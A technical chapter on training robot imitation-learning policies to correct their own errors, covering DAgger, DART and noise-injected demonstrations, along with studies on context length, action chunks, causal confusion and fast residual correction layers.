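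## Training a policy to correct its own errors in closed loop

A closed-loop rollout works well only if the policy has learned how to respond to each new image. If the gripper is 2 mm off its path, the policy needs to output an action that brings it back, which it can learn from training data with states slightly off the demonstrations. It also needs enough memory to determine whether a gripper hovering over a table leg has already finished aligning. Goyal found that replanning seldom shrank an error, and concludes that engineers should explicitly train policies on disturbances instead of expecting ordinary imitation to produce corrections.

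### Labelling the states the policy reaches

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects training data from the policy's own mistakes. It starts with ordinary demonstrations and a policy cloned from them. As Ross and colleagues describe it, each later round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy, or let the policy and the demonstrator share control at random.
2. Have the demonstrator give the right action for every state the robot reached.
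3. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.

If an early policy grips a cube by one corner, the demonstrator can label that state with "open the fingers", and the next policy trains on an example that no ordinary demonstration contained. Sharing control with the demonstrator keeps poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach, but giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best. After the final round, engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

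The guarantee is the linear bound from the section on compounding error, in which u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}.$$

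For an episode of 300 steps, that means hundreds of rounds, far more than people usually run. More rounds also don't make $\varepsilon_N$ small if the correct labels depend on memory that the policy lacks. The corrections from the program with human-like habits in Zeng and colleagues' furniture test had this problem.

The method is hard for a human demonstrator, who has to choose actions for a robot that is doing something else and never sees the effect of those choices. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) call this tedious in *DART* and add that the robot may enter dangerous states and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. In a human-gated version, a person takes over and finishes the task when the policy goes wrong, which is more natural but requires constant supervision or a review of every failure.

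### Disturbing the demonstrator's robot

Laskey and colleagues' alternative, also called DART, leaves the demonstrator in charge but adds random noise to the robot's motion. The demonstrator has to correct the resulting errors to finish the task, so the recordings show how to recover. The noise should resemble the errors of the final policy, which doesn't exist yet, so DART estimates it in rounds:

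1. Record demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a policy on all the data so far.
3. Compare the policy's action with the demonstrator's in the recorded states.
4. Give the next round's noise the same shape as these differences, scaled to the error expected of the final policy.

For noise that follows a bell curve, the last step has a simple formula. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $dd^{\top}$, where d is the difference between the two actions. The new covariance is

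$$\Sigma=\frac{v}{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}\,\hat\Sigma,$$

where v is the squared error per step that the engineers expect from the final policy. Suppose the current policy's typical error is 2 mm sideways and 1 mm forwards. The two squared errors add up to 5 mm². If v is 1.25 mm², DART divides both variances by four and injects noise of 1 mm sideways and 0.5 mm forwards.

On four simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the demonstrator, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the task with a simulated human figure, Humanoid, DART was up to three times faster to compute. The noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the demonstrator. Four people also taught a Toyota robot to push objects aside and grasp the one behind them. Policies trained with DART performed 62% better on average than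 those trained with plain behaviour cloning.

### Why undirected noise can be enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that noise can prevent exponential error growth without several rounds or a special shape. Their procedure collects all the data once:

1. Record half of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other half, let the demonstrator choose an action $a_t$ at each step, but make the robot execute $a_t+\sigma z_t$, where $z_t$ points in a random direction and has a length of at most 1.
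3. Record the undisturbed action $a_t$ as the label.
4. Clone a policy from both halves that predicts one action at a time.

In the two systems from the section on compounding error, many demonstrations kept x at 0, so a learner couldn't tell how the demonstrator would correct an error in x. If noise pushes x to 1 mm while y is 0, the demonstrator responds with u = −1.2 mm in system 1 and u = 0.95 mm in system 2, so one disturbed step is enough for the learner to tell the systems apart and find the right correction.

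Noise of equal strength in all directions may seem wasteful, because some errors matter more than others. But the robot's own dynamics shape its effect. Close to the demonstrated path, a small deviation e changes approximately as

$$e_{t+1}\approx(A_t-B_tK_t)\,e_t+B_t\,\delta_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the robot and objects respond, $K_t$ describes the demonstrator's correction, and $\delta_t$ is a disturbance of the action. A policy's prediction error is also a disturbance of the action, so it spreads through the same equation as the injected noise.

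Suppose the demonstrator's control multiplies sideways errors by 0.9 per step and vertical errors by 0.2. With independent noise of 1 mm per step in each direction, the sideways spread settles at 2.3 mm and the vertical spread at 1.0 mm. The data then contain the largest deviations, along with their corrections, in the sideways direction, where the policy's own errors would also build up most. The data contain few examples of deviations in directions that the noise hardly affects, but the policy's errors hardly affect those directions either.

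This argument applies only to errors that enter through the actions. A peg slipping in the gripper is not such an error, and shaking the arm may never produce a similar slip, so engineers would have to disturb the peg itself during some demonstrations.

The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and policies, and a demonstrator who keeps the robot stable. The robot may be unstable by itself, which is the case where the earlier lower bounds rule out every method that learns from undisturbed demonstrations alone. With half the demonstrations disturbed, Zhang and colleagues obtain

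$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the training distribution},$$

with both errors measured as sums of squared distances. The bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. Under mild extra conditions, even this dependence on T disappears once the policy fits the data well enough.

### How much noise to add

The factor σ² reflects how precisely the learner can estimate a correction. To bring the robot back to the path, a policy must learn how much to change its action for each millimetre of deviation. If its predictions are off by 0.1 mm and the disturbed states lie 1 mm from the path, its estimate of that ratio can be off by about 0.1. If the states lie 5 mm away, the same prediction error changes the estimate by only about 0.02. The policy therefore learns corrections more accurately from larger noise, as long as the required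 correction stays roughly proportional to the deviation.

That condition limits the noise. A peg 5 mm to the side of its hole may hit the rim, and the right response is then to lift it rather than move it proportionally further sideways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

The undisturbed half of the data also prevents errors in states that disturbed demonstrations rarely reach. For example, if a demonstrator returns the robot to its target in a single step, the robot stays exactly there without noise, but with noise it lands about σ away at every step and, if the action has many dimensions, almost never close to the target. A policy could fit all these disturbed states perfectly and still act wrongly at the target, where an undisturbed robot spends most of its time. One undisturbed demonstration would expose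 the mistake. With disturbed demonstrations alone, this error can grow with σ, so very weak noise would be best. Adding undisturbed demonstrations allows the noise to be as strong as the smoothness condition permits.

### Tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on Humanoid and on HalfCheetah, the unstable runner on which action chunks had greatly worsened performance. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each episode lasted up to 300 steps.

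On HalfCheetah, policies trained on a single round of demonstrations with strong enough noise performed about as well as those trained with DAgger and DART, which divided the same number of demonstrations over five rounds. The strongest noise changed each of six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained with the disturbed commands as labels failed badly, but those trained with the undisturbed commands worked even with this much noise. The share of normal demonstrations mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones.

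Strong noise makes Humanoid fall over, which ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore capped the noise at a level where the recordings still contained 80% of the maximum number of steps. Within that limit, plain noise helped reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. They attribute the worse results to the poor policies that DAgger runs while collecting data, and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. Laskey and colleagues had found DART as good as DAgger on their version of this task, so the ranking probably depends on settings.

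In all these running tests, a program supplied the corrections and responded to each disturbance within the same step. A person needs a fraction of a second to respond, so at fifty steps a second, the first few actions recorded after a disturbance would still belong to the old movement. The data would then pair disturbed states with uncorrected actions. The theorem doesn't cover such delays. DART's grasping test shows that adding noise can work when people supply the corrections, but given its robot and task, it doesn't establish how well this would work for fast control.

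| Method | What moves the robot | What the demonstrator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | mostly the learned policy | label every state the policy reaches, over many rounds |
| Human-gated DAgger | the policy, until it goes wrong | spot the mistake and finish the task, over several rounds |
| DART | the demonstrator, plus noise shaped like the policy's errors | complete the task despite the noise, over several rounds |
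| Zhang and colleagues' method | the demonstrator, plus plain noise in half the episodes | complete the task despite the noise, in one round |

### Noise combines poorly with long chunks and with memory

Noise also helped on tool hanging, where Zhang and colleagues added it during half of their 50 demonstrations. But they warn against combining noise with long chunks. A recorded chunk includes the demonstrator's responses to disturbances that came after the chunk's first observation. The policy can't predict those responses from that observation, just as it couldn't predict the gust in the earlier example, so the useful corrections look like random variation.

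Zeng and colleagues added noise to their furniture task, using the program that imitates human habits. Moderate noise raised success both at s = 1 and at horizons of eight or more, but the best horizon didn't clearly move towards 1. The program didn't always return to an earlier stage when noise pushed the robot back, which added ambiguity and may have favoured long horizons, while the mismatch inside chunks may have favoured short horizons.

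Training with noise required restricting the policy to a single image and removing its velocity readings. Recent images and velocities normally show where the demonstrator is heading, but under noise they also show the random disturbances. Engineers who want a policy to correct its errors and use past observations therefore can't assume that the two kinds of training will combine easily.

### Giving the policy a longer memory

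A longer context directly addresses pauses and other habits that a policy can't predict from a single image. In the earlier example of a ten-step pause before inserting a table leg, a policy can use twelve images to determine when the arm arrived, how long the pause has lasted, and whether it has already aligned the leg. A long context can therefore remove an ambiguity that a long chunk only makes less frequent, while still letting the robot react.

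Zeng and colleagues tested this on the furniture task with 200 human demonstrations and contexts of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 images. At ten images a second, the longest context covered two seconds. As the context grew, the best horizon fell from 6 with 2 images to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 images. On the gear, kitchen and block-pushing tasks, a horizon of 1 was also best or nearly best once the context was long enough.

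Long-context policies need more data. With 200 demonstrations from the furniture program with human-like habits, they still did poorly below s = 4. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best ones used 12 to 20 images and s below 4, and succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-image policy. Chance could explain the 2.6-point gap, since each setting had 500 test episodes. The shift in the best horizon is stronger evidence than that gap because it recurred across tasks.

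Several training choices supported the longer contexts. In the furniture and gear tasks, one image encoder processed the whole history and another processed only the two latest images. During training, the researchers hid the second encoder's output 30% of the time to keep the network from relying only on the latest images. The network also learned to reconstruct past actions along with future ones. Without the second encoder, furniture results followed the same trend but varied more between horizons. The kitchen policies did well with a simpler network.

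### Two tasks on real arms

The same researchers then tested two tasks on a pair of real robot arms. In one, the robot had 30 seconds to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle into its cap. In the other, it had two minutes to slide a slip of paper into a plastic bag barely wider than the paper, without creasing it. The policies learned from 516 and 540 human demonstrations and executed ten actions a second. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

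| Task and context length | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pill, 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One pill, 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| One pill, 12 images | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip, 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip, 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip, 12 images | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With s = 2, going from two images to eight raised the total over both tasks from 22 to 35 successes in 40 attempts, which is unlikely to be luck. For someone choosing a policy, the most important comparison is between the best eight-image setting, which succeeded 35 times in 40, and the best two-image setting (s = 8), which succeeded 31 times. That difference could easily be chance. The evidence that memory improves success at short horizons is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats well-chosen open-loop chunks.

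Success at s = 2 was lower with twelve images than with eight in both tasks. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the extra data that a longer context needs, which lowers success once more history stops being useful. Success also depended on the choice of checkpoint, and in the pill task the last checkpoint could succeed up to 40% less often than an earlier one.

### When history makes a policy worse

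*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* reports that memory can instead make a policy succeed less often when it runs, even though the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions more accurately. On a simulated block task, Park and Levine compared policies given the last 25 states with policies given only the current one. Overfitting can't be the reason, because training used a constant supply of new demonstrations.

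One possible reason is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on an input that predicts the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem as "causal misidentification", though it tested its remedy only in simplified settings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance in closed loop.

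For policies with memory, the misleading input is often the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Copying is very accurate when motion is smooth. When a demonstrator steadily accelerates an arm from rest to 100 mm per second over half a second, the arm moves an average of 1 mm per step at 50 steps a second. Repeating the previous displacement gives an error of only 0.08 mm. But a policy that only copies will never start an arm that is standing still, even though its history may contain everything it needs to time the end of a pause.

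The other explanation is the larger input space. One state in the block task has 28 numbers, so 25 states have 700. If the robot makes a small error and then returns to its path, the input to a policy that receives only the current state immediately resembles the training data again. A policy that receives the last 25 states keeps the error in its input for another 24 steps, and that combination of states might not appear in any demonstration, however many the program generates.

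Park and Levine could not determine which explanation is right. Both can also be true at once, since an unfamiliar history may make a copied action wrong, and that action then becomes part of the next history. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of causal confusion has so far required either its own fix or the general but labor-intensive remedy of asking the demonstrator again, as DAgger does.

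### What differs between the two studies

The control rate may explain part of the disagreement. Park and Levine's robot took 50 steps a second, so its 25 states covered only half a second. Zeng and colleagues' furniture policies took ten steps a second, and their best horizon was 1 or 2 only with contexts of about 1.6 seconds or more. Half a second may have been too short to reveal the demonstrator's plan but long enough to encourage copying. Copying is also less accurate at ten steps a second. In the example of the accelerating arm, the arm moves an average of 5 mm per step, and repeating the previous displacement gives an error of 2 mm, or 40%, compared with 8% at 50 steps a second.

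The policies differed too. In closed loop, Park and Levine's policies with history predicted a single action, while Zeng and colleagues' predicted 15 and executed only the first. Lazzati and colleagues found that learning to predict chunks is enough to improve closed-loop rollouts. Park and Levine also used a general-purpose network on exact states, whereas Zeng and colleagues used images and training methods that discourage a policy from ignoring its older observations.

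The results also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In one of Zeng and colleagues' two simulators for the T-shaped block, giving the policy a longer history moved the best horizon towards 1, as they expected, but substantially lowered success overall. They suspect causal confusion, made worse by plain images in which different parts of the block look alike.

A direct test would be fairly easy because Park and Levine's benchmark includes versions of most tasks that run at ten steps a second. Training the same policies at both rates with equally long histories, predicting either one action or many, would show which of these differences matters.

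### Fast corrections to a slow plan

Some robots combine a slow policy that predicts chunks with a small, fast network that uses feedback to adjust each action just before the arm executes it. The slow policy provides memory and keeps the plan consistent. Several such designs use touch or force sensors, which can detect a slip that joint sensors miss.

In the earlier example, a peg slips 3 mm after the third move of a 16-action chunk. A fast layer that detects the slip and can add up to 1 mm to each planned move could make up the 3 mm in three steps, long before an open-loop robot would receive its next image. If the hole had moved 100 mm, however, the layer could add at most 13 mm over the remaining 13 moves, while the plan kept lowering the peg in the wrong place.

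Not every design has such a fixed limit, but Zeng and colleagues describe a similar restriction in the ones they review. The fast network usually receives fewer observations than the slow policy. It also starts from the slow policy's output, which is either a compressed plan or a chunk that still needs its last refinement passes. It can therefore refine the current motion, but larger changes, such as taking another route or grasping again, have to wait for the slow policy.

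A fast layer also needs suitable training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes an added network that can solve its imitation problem exactly by copying its input, however much data it is trained on. A corrective layer trained only on demonstrations where the slow plan was already right can likewise fit them perfectly by leaving every action unchanged. To learn to correct, it needs examples where the plan was wrong and the demonstrator or another source supplied a better action.
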